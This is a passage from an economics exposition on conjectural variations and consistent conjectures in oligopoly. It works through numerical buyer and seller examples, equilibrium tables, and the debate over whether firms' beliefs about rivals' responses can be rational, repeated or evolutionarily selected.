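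A continuum of other equilibria lies between and beyond these rows. With a β of 9, each buyer takes one unit at a price of 2 and has a surplus of 9.5, less than at the Nash equilibrium. Slopes of zero or more can support any equal purchases above zero and up to 4 units each. Slightly negative slopes support larger purchases. If each buyer expects a bulk discount, with a β of −1/3 and an α of 10.5, each buys 4.5 units at a price of 9. The last unit is worth only 7.5 to each buyer, but both think that buying less would raise the price.

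The buyers can also disagree about the slope. If one has a β of 6 and the other a β of 0.75, the first buys 1 unit, the second buys 4, and both pay the price of 5 they expected. The cautious buyer's surplus is 6.5 and the other's is 20. As long as both repeat these purchases, the price matches what each expects, so neither learns anything about the slope and the disagreement persists.

### How far restrictions on beliefs narrow the outcomes

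Wellman and Hu studied this multiplicity in an exchange economy, where each agent starts with an endowment of goods and trades some of them for others. Their first theorem shows that if agents can believe anything about the prices they would face, conjectural equilibrium can support every feasible allocation that all agents prefer to their endowments. An allocation is feasible if the agents together receive no more of each good than exists.

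The theorem holds because an agent can be pessimistic about every trade it doesn't make. For any such allocation, each agent can believe that it can make the trade leading there, but that the terms of every other trade would be so bad that it would be better off keeping its endowment. Since the agent prefers the proposed trade to its endowment, that trade is its best choice. It makes the trade, gets the terms it expected and never tests its other beliefs. In the buyers' example, each buyer might think that 4.5 units cost 9 each and that any other quantity costs 100 per unit. Buying 4.5 units gives it a surplus of about 3.4 and buying nothing gives it zero, so it buys 4.5. A conjecture cannot leave an agent worse off than it would be with its endowment, because the agent can always refuse to trade.

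The second theorem requires the agents' conjectures to agree with a single observed price. This narrows the set because everyone's trade must then balance at the same rate of exchange. For example, two farmers might sell apples to the same baker, one for two loaves per apple and the other for four. Arbitrary conjectures could support this if all three gain, since each farmer could have a different belief about the available terms. With a single price, both farmers must get the same number of loaves per apple. The requirement doesn't determine that price or how much each person trades at it. In the buyers' example it excludes nothing, because both buyers already pay the same price. Pessimistic beliefs can still support every equal purchase below 4.8 units, since each leaves the buyers better off than not trading.

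In this example, linear conjectures allow just as many equal purchases. For any x below 4.8, a slope of 12/x − 3 makes x the best choice, provided α adjusts. Wellman and Hu's third theorem shows that infinitely many equilibria remain under a much tighter restriction, where only one agent has a linear conjecture and all the others are price takers.

In the competitive equilibrium, the one strategic agent conjectures a slope of zero. If the slope is slightly different from zero, the agent's demand changes a little and, provided the other traders' demands respond smoothly, a slightly different price clears the market. The intercept of the conjecture can then adjust so that the agent expects this new price. Each slope in some range around zero therefore has its own equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

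The buyers' example makes the range visible. Suppose buyer 2 is a price taker and buyer 1 has a slope of β. Buyer 2 purchases until 12 − x₂ equals the price, so x₂ = 6 − x₁/2, and buyer 1's equilibrium purchase is

x₁ = 12/(3 + 2β)

With a β of 0.5, buyer 1 takes 3 units at a price of 7.5 and has a surplus of 9, compared with 8 if it had been a price taker too. With a β of 1, its surplus is 8.64. With a β of 2, it buys so little that its surplus drops to 7.35. Buyer 1 gains from acting strategically only if β is between 0 and 1.5, and it can't tell whether this is so from the fact that its conjecture is fulfilled. Wellman and Hu found something similar when they simulated an agent that learns its conjecture from experience. The agent's outcome depended heavily on its initial belief, and it sometimes did worse than if it had never tried to model the others.

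### Requiring the slope to be right

Many of these equilibria would break down if a trader tested its conjecture by slightly changing the quantity it trades. In the cartel row of the table, a buyer expects the price to rise by 0.2 if it buys another tenth of a unit, but the price rises by only 0.1 if the other buyer's purchases don't change. An economist might therefore accept only those equilibria in which each trader is right about both the price and its slope at the quantity it trades.

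If the correct slope is the one that holds when the other buyer's purchases are fixed, β must be 1 for both buyers. Each then buys 12/(3 + 1) = 3 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. The same requirement in the sellers' example makes the slope −1 and gives Cournot's 30 units each. More generally, a trader's best choice depends on the level and slope of its conjecture, so if both are correct, its first-order condition is the same as in a Nash equilibrium.

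Silvestre (1977), in *A model of general equilibrium with monopolistic behavior*, extended this requirement from single markets to whole economies for firms that set prices. Gary-Bobo (1989), in *Cournot-Walras and locally consistent equilibria*, did the same for firms that choose quantities. Both proved that equilibria exist in which Negishi's perceived demand curves have the right slope as well as the right level. Such work lies between Negishi's approach and the assumption that firms know their true demand. Bonanno's (1990) survey, *General Equilibrium Theory with Imperfect Competition*, has a section on compromises between the two.

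*Corporate self-regulation of imperfect competition* (Crès and Tvede, 2022) describes Gary-Bobo's definition of k-consistent equilibrium, which allows for different degrees of accuracy. Each firm perceives a Taylor expansion of its true inverse demand that matches the curve's level and first k derivatives at the current output. With k = 1, the firm has a linear conjecture with the correct slope, and a higher k adds curvature. An expansion with k = 0 would match only the level, like a price taker's constant conjecture.

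The title of an earlier paper, Gary-Bobo (1987), *Locally consistent oligopolistic equilibria are Cournot-Walras equilibria*, states the link with fully informed firms. In economies where this link holds, a firm that knows only one point on its demand curve and the slope there can make the same choice as a firm that knows the entire curve. This is far less knowledge than Cournot-Walras theory seemed to require.

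A firm that knows its demand only locally can miss its most profitable output when profits have more than one peak. Suppose a single seller with a unit cost of 10 can sell q units at a price of 100 − q, up to 60 units. Between 60 and 100 units, the price stays at 40 because a large group of less wealthy customers would start buying at that price. If the seller produces 45 units and sells them at 55, it is right about the price and slope of demand at that point and earns 2,025, but it could earn 3,000 by selling 100 units at 40. Dehez and colleagues see such local choices as unavoidable in their model and argue that it is unrealistic to expect a firm to know its demand far from what it has experienced.

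Kinked demand curves raise another difficulty, because there is no single correct slope at a kink. Canning and Jin give an example with two firms whose products are partial substitutes and whose unit costs are 0.25 and 0.8. In the Nash equilibrium, the low-cost firm charges 0.6 and sells 0.4 units. The other firm charges its cost of 0.8 and sells nothing, but it would gain customers if the low-cost firm raised its price even slightly. The low-cost firm would therefore lose sales at a rate of 4/3 units per unit of price if it raised its price. If it cut its price, it would gain sales at a rate of only 1, because the other firm has no sales left to lose. Neither change is profitable, so 0.6 is the firm's optimal price. But the first-order condition holds there only if the firm believes the rate is 8/7, which is wrong for both increases and cuts. Canning and Jin show that this market has a Nash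 equilibrium but no equilibrium with correct slopes.

They solve this by accepting any slope between the two one-sided rates. With this wider definition, they prove that an equilibrium exists in an economy where price-setting firms also sell to one another. Earlier results had largely avoided such trade. Gary-Bobo's firms buy inputs only from consumers, and Silvestre's use each input in a fixed proportion to output. Canning and Jin illustrate the problem with a computer maker and a software company that buy from each other. When computers become more expensive, the fall in the software company's demand for them depends on how it adjusts its own price and output. That adjustment depends on the demand slope the software company perceives, which depends partly on the computer maker's demand. Neither firm's true slope can be worked out without the other's, so all the slopes have to be found together.

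Even then, the firms' slopes are correct only within limits. Canning and Jin assume that no firm considers how its own decisions change its customers' incomes. Dehez and colleagues point to a further ambiguity, which affects both perceived and true demand. Only relative prices matter in general equilibrium, so the theorist has to choose a unit for measuring profit, such as an hour of labour or a basket of goods. A firm with market power changes relative prices when it changes its output, so the output that maximizes profit measured in labour may not maximize profit measured in goods. The choice of unit can therefore change the equilibrium.

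Correct beliefs do not always lead to a unique outcome, either. Heller and Starr (1979), in *Unemployment Equilibrium with Myopic Complete Information*, studied an economy in which quantities adjust but prices stay fixed. Each agent knows exactly what it would receive for any offer, as long as the other agents' offers stay the same. Heller and Starr found equilibria with unemployment even at prices that could have balanced supply and demand in every market, and one class of examples has a continuum of them. Agents judge their own opportunities correctly in these equilibria, but other agents' choices keep those opportunities poor. Workers who foresee too little work cut their spending, so firms correctly expect weak sales and hire accordingly.

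Two buyers with a β of 1 are a simpler case because their best responses cross only once. But the price rises by 1 for each extra unit only while the other buyer's purchases stay fixed. The best-response function x = 4 − y/3 implies that the other buyer would eventually cut its purchases by a third of a unit for each unit the first one adds. A buyer that waited for this reaction before measuring its price impact would find a slope of 2/3.

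## Consistent conjectures: beliefs that match rivals' actual responses

Suppose both buyers discover the slope of 2/3 and start to act on it. Each now expects the other to buy a third of a unit less for every unit it adds, so r is −1/3. But a buyer with conjecture r has the best response (12 − y)/(3 + r), so a new r changes how it reacts. With r at −1/3, each buyer cuts its purchases by 3/8 of a unit when the other adds one, so the conjecture of −1/3 no longer matches the buyers' actual responses.

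A consistent conjecture stays correct when traders act on it. Timothy Bresnahan set out this requirement for two firms in *Duopoly Models with Consistent Conjectures* (1981), and Perry (1982) applied it to more than two in *Oligopoly and Consistent Conjectural Variations*. In Perry's definition, a conjectural variation is consistent if it equals the other firms' optimal response at the equilibrium the conjecture produces. A firm must therefore be right about the slope of its rivals' reaction curve as well as their current output, and that slope depends on what the rivals conjecture.

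Economists hoped that this requirement would determine r, which until then could be set to fit almost any price. Hollway suggests that the idea became popular around 1980, long after Leontief's review, because economists had by then accepted rational expectations, the assumption that the people in a model make forecasts that agree with it. Critics objected that rivals who choose once and simultaneously cannot respond at all. Müller and Normann later defended consistency on evolutionary grounds in *Conjectural variations and evolutionary stability* (2002).

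### Constant costs lead to the competitive price

In the sellers' example, firm 1's best response is (90 − q₂)/(2 + r₁). It therefore changes its output by −1/(2 + r₁) for each unit firm 2 adds, and firm 2's conjecture is consistent if r₂ equals this number. The same must hold with the firms swapped:

r₂ = −1/(2 + r₁) and r₁ = −1/(2 + r₂)

Multiplying out and subtracting one equation from the other shows that r₁ and r₂ must be equal. Their common value satisfies r(2 + r) = −1, or

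(r + 1)² = 0

The only solution is r = −1. The price equals the unit cost of 10, and neither firm makes a profit.

Two firms that predict each other's responses correctly make no profit because a firm that expects its rival to cut output in response to its own increase also cuts its own output more when the rival expands. At r = 0, a firm thinks each extra unit it produces lowers the price by 1, and it cuts its output by half a unit when its rival adds one. At r = −1/2, it thinks each extra unit lowers the price by only 1/2, and it cuts its output by two thirds of a unit. If both firms start as Cournot firms and keep replacing r with the response they would actually get, r goes from 0 to −1/2, −2/3, −3/4 and so on towards −1. The price falls from 40 to 28, 22.9 and 20, and approaches 10.

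At r = −1, both reaction lines are q₁ + q₂ = 90, so the split of the 90 units is indeterminate. Holt (1982), in *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis*, reports that if demand is linear and firms have identical products and the same constant unit cost, consistent conjectures also make price equal cost with more than two firms, whether they choose prices or quantities. In this example, consistency therefore gives the Bertrand model's price of 10 rather than Cournot's 40, even when firms choose quantities. In Holt's laboratory test, however, Cournot's model predicted behaviour better than consistent conjectures did.

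### Rising costs

Now add q²/2 to each firm's total cost, so that marginal cost is 10 + q. Firm 1 produces until 100 − q₁ − q₂ − (1 + r)q₁ = 10 + q₁, which gives

q₁ = (90 − q₂)/(3 + r)

The consistency condition becomes r = −1/(3 + r), or

r² + 3r + 1 = 0

One solution is r = (−3 + √5)/2, about −0.38. Each firm then produces 90/(4 + r), about 24.9 units, at a price of about 50.2. With the same costs, Cournot firms would produce 22.5 each and price takers 30. The other solution is about −2.62. A firm with this conjecture would expect its own expansion to raise the price so strongly that the output satisfying the first-order condition would minimize its expected profit.

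Rising marginal costs change the answer because they limit how much a rival cuts output. When firm 1 adds a unit, the price falls and firm 2 cuts back. If firm 2 is a price taker with a constant unit cost, it cuts a whole unit, which returns the price to 10. With rising costs, its marginal cost falls as it cuts, so it stops after half a unit, when marginal cost equals the price. Firms that expect a full offset (r = −1) are therefore wrong. Cournot firms are also wrong, because they expect no response when the rival would actually cut a third of a unit. The consistent value of r lies between these two actual responses, −1/2 and −1/3.

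Menezes and Quiggin give Bresnahan's general solution for linear demand and linear marginal cost. In the sellers' example, if marginal cost is 10 + cq, it reduces to

r = [−(2 + c) + √(c² + 4c)]/2

| Steepness of marginal cost, c | Consistent r | Cournot output per firm | Consistent output per firm | Price-taking output per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.1 | −0.73 | 29.0 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
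| 1 | −0.38 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 30 |
| 10 | −0.08 | 6.92 | 6.97 | 7.5 |

The competitive result is sensitive to the slope of marginal cost, and a slope of only 0.1 moves r more than a quarter of the way from −1 to 0. When marginal cost rises steeply, firms hardly respond to each other, so Cournot's assumption is nearly correct. Perry also finds, for a fixed number of firms, that competitive behaviour is consistent if marginal cost is constant and that behaviour between competitive and Cournot is consistent if it rises.

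The buyers' example leads to the same equation, r² + 3r + 1 = 0, because the declining value of additional units limits each buyer's response in the same way that rising costs limit a seller's. At r = −0.38, each buyer takes about 3.3 units, between the Nash quantity of 3 and the price-taking quantity of 4, and the price is 6.6.

### Free entry

Perry also redefines consistency to allow for firms that enter or leave the market, and finds that only competitive behaviour is then consistent, even if marginal cost rises. To see why, suppose that each firm in the rising-cost example must also pay a fixed cost of 50 to operate. Rivals enter or leave until they earn zero profit, and each active rival produces its best output given r. These two conditions determine the price and each rival's output, whatever firm 1 does. If firm 1 adds a unit, the rivals' total output must therefore fall by one unit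 to return the price to its original level, so r is −1.

Each firm then acts as a price taker and produces until its marginal cost, 10 + q, equals the price. Zero profit means the price also equals the firm's average cost, 50/q + 10 + q/2. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 10 units and the price is 20. At that price, the market supports eight firms.

This reasoning assumes the number of firms can change by fractions. In the example, a firm that adds one unit would need to drive out a tenth of a rival. In reality, all seven rivals might stay and accept a small loss, or one might leave and remove 10 units from the market. The result is more plausible for a market with hundreds of small firms, where price taking was already a good approximation.

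### When a consistent conjecture exists, and when there are many

Consistent conjectures need not exist. Suppose marginal cost falls slightly with output, from 10 to 10 − 0.1q. Cournot firms would still have an equilibrium at about 31 units each, but the consistency condition becomes r² + 1.9r + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. If the firms start from r = 0 and keep updating to their rival's actual response, r passes −0.95 after four rounds. Beyond that value, the first-order condition again gives the lowest expected profit, so the firms never reach a consistent conjecture.

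Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, work out a general theory for two players with quadratic costs. Each player may choose several numbers at once, such as an output for every day of the week, and expects the other's choices to be a linear function of its own. Player i's cost depends on a matrix A_i for its own choices, B_i for the interaction between the two players' choices, and D_i for the other player's choices. If L_i is the matrix of responses that player i expects from player j, consistency requires

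L_jᵀ(A_i + B_iᵀL_i) + B_i + D_iL_i = 0

for each player. These are coupled Riccati equations, a matrix version of a quadratic equation. The sellers' example is the case where every matrix is a single number. Treating profit as negative cost, A is 2, B is 1 and D is 0, so the equation becomes L_j(2 + L_i) + 1 = 0, as before. With the added cost of q²/2, A is 3.

A solution is an equilibrium only if each player's choice minimizes its expected cost, which must be checked separately. Calderone and colleagues also examine whether players would reach a solution by repeatedly replacing their conjectures with each other's actual responses, using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from both players' costs. If player 1 chooses d numbers and the d largest eigenvalues are strictly larger in magnitude than the rest, exactly one solution is stable, meaning that players who start close enough to it converge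 to it.

In the sellers' example with rising costs, the eigenvalues are about 6.85 and 0.15, and the stable solution is r = −0.38. Updating from r = 0 gives −0.333, −0.375 and −0.381, so the firms nearly reach the stable solution in three rounds. The textbook case of linear demand and constant costs is exceptional because both eigenvalues are 1 and the two solutions merge at r = −1. Firms whose conjectures start above −1 approach it ever more slowly, and those whose conjectures start just below it move away.

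Calderone and colleagues simulated this updating in five randomly generated games in which one player chose 50 numbers and the other chose 60, and it converged each time. Much less is known outside the quadratic case. Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, note that even two firms with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjecture that is a polynomial.

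Uniqueness depends on which conjectures the theory allows. Bresnahan proposed a more general definition of consistency in 1983, and Klemperer and Meyer (1988), in *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria*, showed by construction that every outcome satisfies it. The sellers' example with constant costs suggests why. So far r has been constant, but a firm could expect a different response depending on how much its rival already produces. Suppose each firm has r = 1 at the cartel output of 22.5, and lowers r by 8/45 for each unit its rival adds. If firm 2 adds a little output, firm 1 has a reason to cut back because the price has fallen, but also a reason to expand because it now expects less matching from firm 2. The second effect is stronger, and on balance firm 1 matches the increase one for one. Each firm's expectation of matching is therefore correct, so the cartel outcome is consistent.

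The same method works at other outputs. The first-order condition gives the r that supports the output, and the rate at which r changes can then be chosen so that the actual response equals r. Nothing explains why a firm's expectations should change at this rate, so if r can vary this way, consistent conjectures are no more informative than the arbitrary ones they replaced. The earlier calculations gave a unique result because they required r to be constant.

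### Responses to a rival and responses to a shock

Holloway (1992), in *Consistent Conjectures in Symmetric Equilibria*, concludes that if firms are identical and their number is fixed, the only consistent conjecture is the cartel's, whatever the shapes of demand and cost. This seems to contradict all of the results above. Holloway presents it as a simple point that Perry and others had missed.

When something outside the industry changes, such as demand or the cost of raw materials, identical firms all change their output by the same amount. A conjecture is consistent in Holloway's sense if it matches the ratio of the rivals' total change to the firm's own change. With two firms, this ratio is always 1. With n firms, it is n − 1, so the consistent conjecture is r = n − 1, which leads to the cartel price.

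In the sellers' example, suppose the firms are Cournot competitors and demand rises from 100 − Q to 106 − Q. Each firm raises its output from 30 to 32, so firm 1 sees its rival match its increase. But if demand hadn't changed and firm 1 had added the 2 units on its own, firm 2 would have cut its output by 1. Bresnahan and Perry require a conjecture to match this second response, which is the one that matters to a firm deciding whether to expand.

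The choice of shock matters too. If only firm 1's cost falls, firm 2's costs and the demand curve stay the same, so firm 2 moves along its reaction line. The ratio of firm 2's output change to firm 1's is then −1/(2 + r), which again gives Bresnahan's condition.

The same economist defends the unusual definition in *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*, where the name appears as Hollway. If firms with conjectures have no reaction curves, as that paper argues, then they have no response to a rival's deviation that a conjecture could match. The analyst can only shift demand or costs and compare how all the outputs move. Hollway acknowledges that firms which form beliefs from such movements mistake correlation for causation, but holds that the two coincide when conjectures are consistent. That claim depends on the absence of reaction curves. If rivals do react to each other's output,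 a firm can learn very little from a shared shock about what would happen if it acted alone.

The two definitions also give different results under free entry. Holloway (1994), in *Consistent Comparative Statics for the Food Industries*, finds that no consistent conjecture exists when identical firms can enter and leave, whereas Perry finds that the competitive one is consistent. For conjectures between the competitive and cartel values, Holloway's condition holds only if the number of firms falls in the right proportion when a shock raises each firm's output. The model's equilibrium conditions never produce that combination. Holloway attributes these negative results to the assumption that firms are identical rather than to the idea of consistency.

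### Consistency can raise or lower profits

In the examples so far, consistent conjectures, as Bresnahan and Perry define them, have made the traders worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. Each seller's profit falls from 900 to zero with constant costs and from about 759 to 692 with rising costs. Each buyer's surplus falls from 13.5 to 12.3.

The mathematician Geert Jan Olsder constructed an example with the opposite result, which Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, reproduce. The two players choose x₁ and x₂ and receive

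J₁ = (x₁ − 84)(756 − 12.5x₁ + 21x₂)

J₂ = (x₂ − 50)(560 + 25x₁ − 50x₂)

These formulas have the same form as the profits of two sellers of different products who set prices x₁ and x₂ and have unit costs of 84 and 50. Morri and colleagues print 24 instead of 25 in J₂, but the equilibria they report are correct only with 25. Using 25 raises player 2's payoffs from the 5,284 and 14,124 they report to the values in the table.

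| Equilibrium | x₁ | x₂ | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 124.0 | 61.6 | 19,980 | 6,722 |
| Consistent conjectures | 164.4 | 81.0 | 32,321 | 19,220 |

Morri and colleagues also use the word "consistent" for conjectures that are merely fulfilled, but the equilibrium in the table meets the stricter condition on slopes. If player 1 expects x₂ to rise by a for each unit it adds to x₁, and player 2 expects x₁ to rise by b for each unit it adds to x₂, the conditions are

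b = 21/(25 − 21a) and a = 1/(4 − b)

The solution that maximizes both sellers' expected payoffs is a = 5/14 and b = 1.2. Each seller is right to expect the other to follow a price increase, so both charge more and earn more. Sellers who choose quantities expect their rival to cut output when they produce more, which encourages them to produce too much.

We cannot conclude that consistency favours firms that set prices and hurts those that set quantities. Suppose that each of the two brands from the earlier example costs 10 per unit to make, and that a firm charging p₁ sells 208 − 10p₁ + 6p₂ units when its rival charges p₂. The consistent conjecture is that when a firm raises its price, its rival will raise its own by a third as much.

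| Outcome | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in prices | 22 | 1,440 |
| Consistent conjectures | 24 | 1,568 |
| Nash equilibrium in quantities | 26.2 | 1,670 |
| Cartel | 31 | 1,764 |

The consistent outcome is the same whether these firms set prices or quantities, because a firm that correctly expects its rival's response chooses among the same combinations of prices and sales either way. The Nash outcome differs between the two cases, as it did in Cournot's and Bertrand's models. Moving to consistent conjectures therefore raises each firm's profit by 128 if the firms had been taking each other's price as given, and lowers it by about 102 if they had been taking each other's quantity as given.

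## The objection that simultaneous rivals cannot respond, and the replies to it

Consistency requires a firm to be right about how its rival would respond. In the standard textbook setting, however, the rival cannot respond, because both firms choose output at the same time and the game ends once the market sets the price. Game theorists therefore object that only a conjecture of zero response makes sense.

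### Why zero seems the only rational conjecture

The objection rests on three premises:

1. Each firm chooses its output once, and both choose at the same time.
2. A firm cannot react to an output it has not seen.
3. Both firms know this, and they also know the demand curve and each other's costs.

Since firm 2 cannot see firm 1's output, it would produce the same amount even if firm 1 added a unit. Firm 1 knows this, so its r should be 0. Firm 2's r should be 0 for the same reason, and in the sellers' example each firm then produces 30 units, which is the Nash equilibrium. According to Rasmusen, expecting no response is the only belief that supports an equilibrium in which neither firm is mistaken.

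Firms' ability to predict each other does not answer the objection. Firm 2 may work out that firm 1 will produce 30, but it would not necessarily have foreseen 31 if firm 1 had produced 31. The philosopher Allan Gibbard draws this distinction for games in general. A player can reasonably expect a rational opponent to foresee the player's actual choice, but not whatever the player might have done instead.

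Daughety (1985), in *Reconsidering Cournot*, derives the conjecture instead of assuming it. Firm 1's best output depends on what it expects from firm 2, which depends on what firm 2 expects from firm 1, and so on without end. In the sellers' example, suppose this chain starts from a guess that one firm will produce x. The best response to x is 45 − x/2, and the best response to that is 22.5 + x/4. Each further step halves the weight on x, so the outputs converge to 30 whatever the initial guess.

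Daughety concludes that the Cournot equilibrium is consistent, and adds that *Reconsidering Cournot* can also be read as a static account of that equilibrium, one that needs no conjectures. Bresnahan and Perry reached a different conclusion because they asked how a rival would adjust to a firm's actual output. In Daughety's model, each firm responds only to its forecast of the other's output, so an unforeseen extra unit from one firm does not change what its rival produces.

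Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, objects that the consistency requirement itself depends on an invisible "deus ex machina" that doesn't optimize. According to the Office of Fair Trading, Makowski's point is that the usual test checks only whether the responding firm would want to stay at its new output, not whether it would choose to move there from its original output. Makowski shows that sometimes it wouldn't choose to move.

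The sellers' example has a related problem. At the consistent conjecture of −1, both firms produce 45 units and earn nothing. If firm 2 could see firm 1's 45 units and then make a final choice, it would produce 22.5 and earn about 506. It stays at 45 only because it expects firm 1 to offset any cut, which firm 1 cannot do because it has no further move.

Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, argue that consistency has drawn even stronger criticism than conjectural variations in general. As evidence, they cite Makowski's paper and Lindh's (1992) *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures: Coming back to Cournot*.

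Figuières and colleagues (2004), whom the Office of Fair Trading quotes, see three ways to justify other conjectures. The firms may lack complete information, they may lack common knowledge of the game, or the static model may misdescribe a situation that unfolds over time. Conjectural equilibrium relies on missing information, as when a biased demand estimate gives a firm the wrong price slope, but a belief about the rival's response is harder to defend.

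### Static conjectures as shorthand for repeated play

Most real firms meet more than once, so they can respond to each other with a delay. A static model with the right r might then give the same outcome as a dynamic game that is too complicated to solve each time. Whether it does depends on how firms respond in the dynamic game.

Kalai and Stanford (1985), whose work the Office of Fair Trading summarizes, studied two firms that meet in every period and set their outputs as a linear function of the other's previous output. With linear demand, such rules can support any outcome from the competitive one to the cartel. But many of these rules include responses that a firm would not want to carry out when the time came. If each rule must be the firm's best choice after every possible history, only the Cournot outcome remains, and neither firm responds to the other. The other outcomes become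 possible again if firms react very quickly and accept slightly less than the highest possible profit.

Dockner (1992) assumes that changing output is costly, which gives firms a reason to respond to each other. Today's output affects tomorrow's, so a firm that expands can expect its rival to cut back later. Suppose firm 2 cuts half a unit for each unit firm 1 adds, starting in the next period, and firm 1 values each period's profit at nine tenths of the previous period's. Later periods carry nine tenths of the total weight, so if firm 1 adds a unit permanently, the weighted average response is −0.45. In Dockner's model, both firms reason this way and produce more than Cournot firms. The long-run outcome always matches a static model with an r of zero or less, and its value depends on the adjustment costs and how much firms value the future.

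Cabral (1995) obtained conjectures of the opposite sign by using punishments. In the sellers' example, suppose that when a firm exceeds the agreed output, its rival floods the market for one period, leaving the firm with no profit, and then both return to the agreement. Cheating on the cartel raises a firm's profit by about 127 and costs it 1,012.5 one period later, so it doesn't pay if the firm values next period's profit at least one eighth as much as this period's. If firms value next period's profit only one twentieth as much, they can't sustain the cartel, but they can hold their outputs down to about 25.3 each. A static model gives the same outputs when r is 0.56.

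The same calculation gives an r of 2.7 when the weight is one half and 4.4 when it is nine tenths. The Office of Fair Trading reports these values from Cabral's model and considers them unreasonable. They are unreasonable for two firms, because any r above 1 means the firms produce less than a cartel would, which they could sustain but would not want. With four firms, the cartel output requires an r of 3, so an r of 2.7 brings output close to the cartel's. The Office of Fair Trading also says that Cabral's result holds only for linear duopolies, while Müller and Normann describe it as covering any linear oligopoly. In the sellers' example, the relation between the weight and r is the same for any number of firms.

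| Dynamic game | How a rival responds | Static r with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Stanford, rules that are best after every history | Not at all | 0 |
| Kalai and Stanford, fast reactions and nearly best rules | In proportion to the firm's last output | Any value from −1 to 1 |
| Dockner, costly changes in output | By gradually cutting output when the firm expands | 0 or less |
| Cabral, temporary punishment | By flooding the market if the firm expands | 0 or more |

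An economist must therefore know a good deal about the dynamic game before choosing even the sign of r, and by then may no longer need the shorthand. The Office of Fair Trading also doubts that Dockner's and Cabral's results would hold if their assumptions changed slightly. As Müller and Normann point out, such models justify the outcome of a static conjecture but don't explain the conjecture itself.

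In *Consistent Conjectures, Equilibria and Dynamic Games*, Jean-Marie and Tidball (2005) build conjectures into the dynamic game. They define several degrees of consistency and prove that under the one called feedback-consistency, the conjectural equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria in which players condition their choices on the current state of the game. A dynamic model with feedback-consistent conjectures therefore leads to the same outcomes as ordinary game theory.

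Friedman and Mezzetti (2002) assume less accurate beliefs. As the Office of Fair Trading describes their model, each firm expects a rival's next price to equal its current price plus a fraction of the firm's own latest price change. For example, a firm that has just raised its price by 5 and expects its rival to match half the increase predicts that a rival charging 10 will next charge 12.5. The prediction may be wrong while prices are moving, but once they settle, every firm correctly expects no change. Prices can settle at outcomes ranging from the competitive one to full cooperation, so the model allows for responses but does not narrow the possible values of r.

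### Selection among conjectures

Some economists concede that firms cannot reach a nonzero conjecture by reasoning, and ask whether firms that happen to have one would do better than others. Dixon and Somma imagine a large population of firms that meet in random pairs. Each firm has a fixed r, and each pair produces the outputs that their conjectures imply. More profitable conjectures spread, perhaps because firms copy successful competitors, managers take their ideas to new employers, or unprofitable firms go bankrupt. A conjecture is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly all firms have it, a few firms with a different one cannot do better.

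In the version of the sellers' example where marginal cost is 10 + q, the consistent conjecture is −0.38. The table shows a firm's profit when it holds this conjecture and when it holds Cournot's.

| | Rival has r = 0 | Rival has r = −0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has r = 0 | 759 | 677 |
| Firm has r = −0.38 | 771 | 692 |

In a population of Cournot firms, a newcomer with r = −0.38 earns 771 while the others earn about 759, so its belief spreads. Once most firms share this belief, a Cournot firm earns only 677, so the Cournot belief cannot spread again. A more extreme belief doesn't help either, since a firm with r = −1/2 would earn 690 in that population. These results follow from the rival's reaction line, which shows the rival's output for each output of the firm. The firm's own r determines where on this line the pair ends up, and the firm earns the most when its r equals the line's actual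 slope, as consistency requires.

Dixon and Somma find that if the population starts with conjectures spaced closely enough from −1 to 1, only those close to the consistent one survive. Müller and Normann find that the consistent conjecture is also the only stable one when firms sell different products, whether they compete in quantities or prices.

Neither result covers the original sellers' example, in which firms choose quantities of identical products at a constant unit cost. If nearly every firm has the consistent r of −1, the price is 10 and no one makes a profit. A Cournot firm that enters this population sells nothing and earns zero, so selection does not remove it. If two Cournot firms meet, each earns 900, so Cournot firms can spread through the population.

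The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games* (Possajennikov, 2015) extends them to aggregative games, such as Cournot competition, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and an aggregate of everyone's choices, such as the total. Only consistent conjectures can be stable when small groups of players are drawn from an infinite population. But if a finite population all plays in the same game, the only conjecture that can be stable is that the aggregate won't change. In a market, a firm with this conjecture believes that rivals will offset any change in its output, so r is −1 and the firm acts as a price taker.

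A firm in a single market can earn more than its rivals by doing something that lowers its own profit but lowers theirs more. In the original sellers' example, if firm 1 raises its output from 30 to 31, the price falls to 39. Firm 1's profit falls by 1, to 899, while firm 2's falls by 30, to 870. If the more profitable firm's behaviour spreads, both firms will keep expanding until the price reaches the unit cost.

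Anufriev and Kopányi's *Oligopoly Game* (2018) examines markets that contain both price takers and strategic firms, with linear demand and rising marginal cost. The price takers earn more than the strategic firms in every mixed market, because all firms sell at the same price and only the price takers produce the most profitable quantity at that price. In one example, a price taker competing with a Cournot firm produces 36 units and earns 648, while the Cournot firm produces 18 and earns 486.

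The price taker would still do better by becoming a Cournot firm, because both would then earn 759. A firm that copies its most profitable competitor therefore becomes a price taker, while one that calculates what it would earn after switching remains a Cournot firm. Anufriev and Kopányi assume that firms make this calculation, and find that a market can be stable only if it has no price takers and not too many firms. In the rising-cost example, a market without price takers is stable with up to four firms. With five, one firm can raise its profit from 248 to 253 by becoming a price taker. When no stable mix exists, firms that learn from their own past profits keep switching between the two types, and a few price takers remain.

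Selection can therefore favour consistent conjectures, price taking or Cournot behaviour, depending on what firms compare. The case for consistent conjectures also assumes that rivals adapt to a firm's beliefs. Müller and Normann assume that each firm knows its opponent's conjecture when they meet. A Cournot firm that faces a rival with r = −0.38 cuts its output from 22.5 to 21.2 because it knows the rival will produce more. The rival gains from this cut, but the Cournot firm is responding to the rival's conjecture, not to output the rival has already chosen.

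### Choosing a conjecture as a strategy

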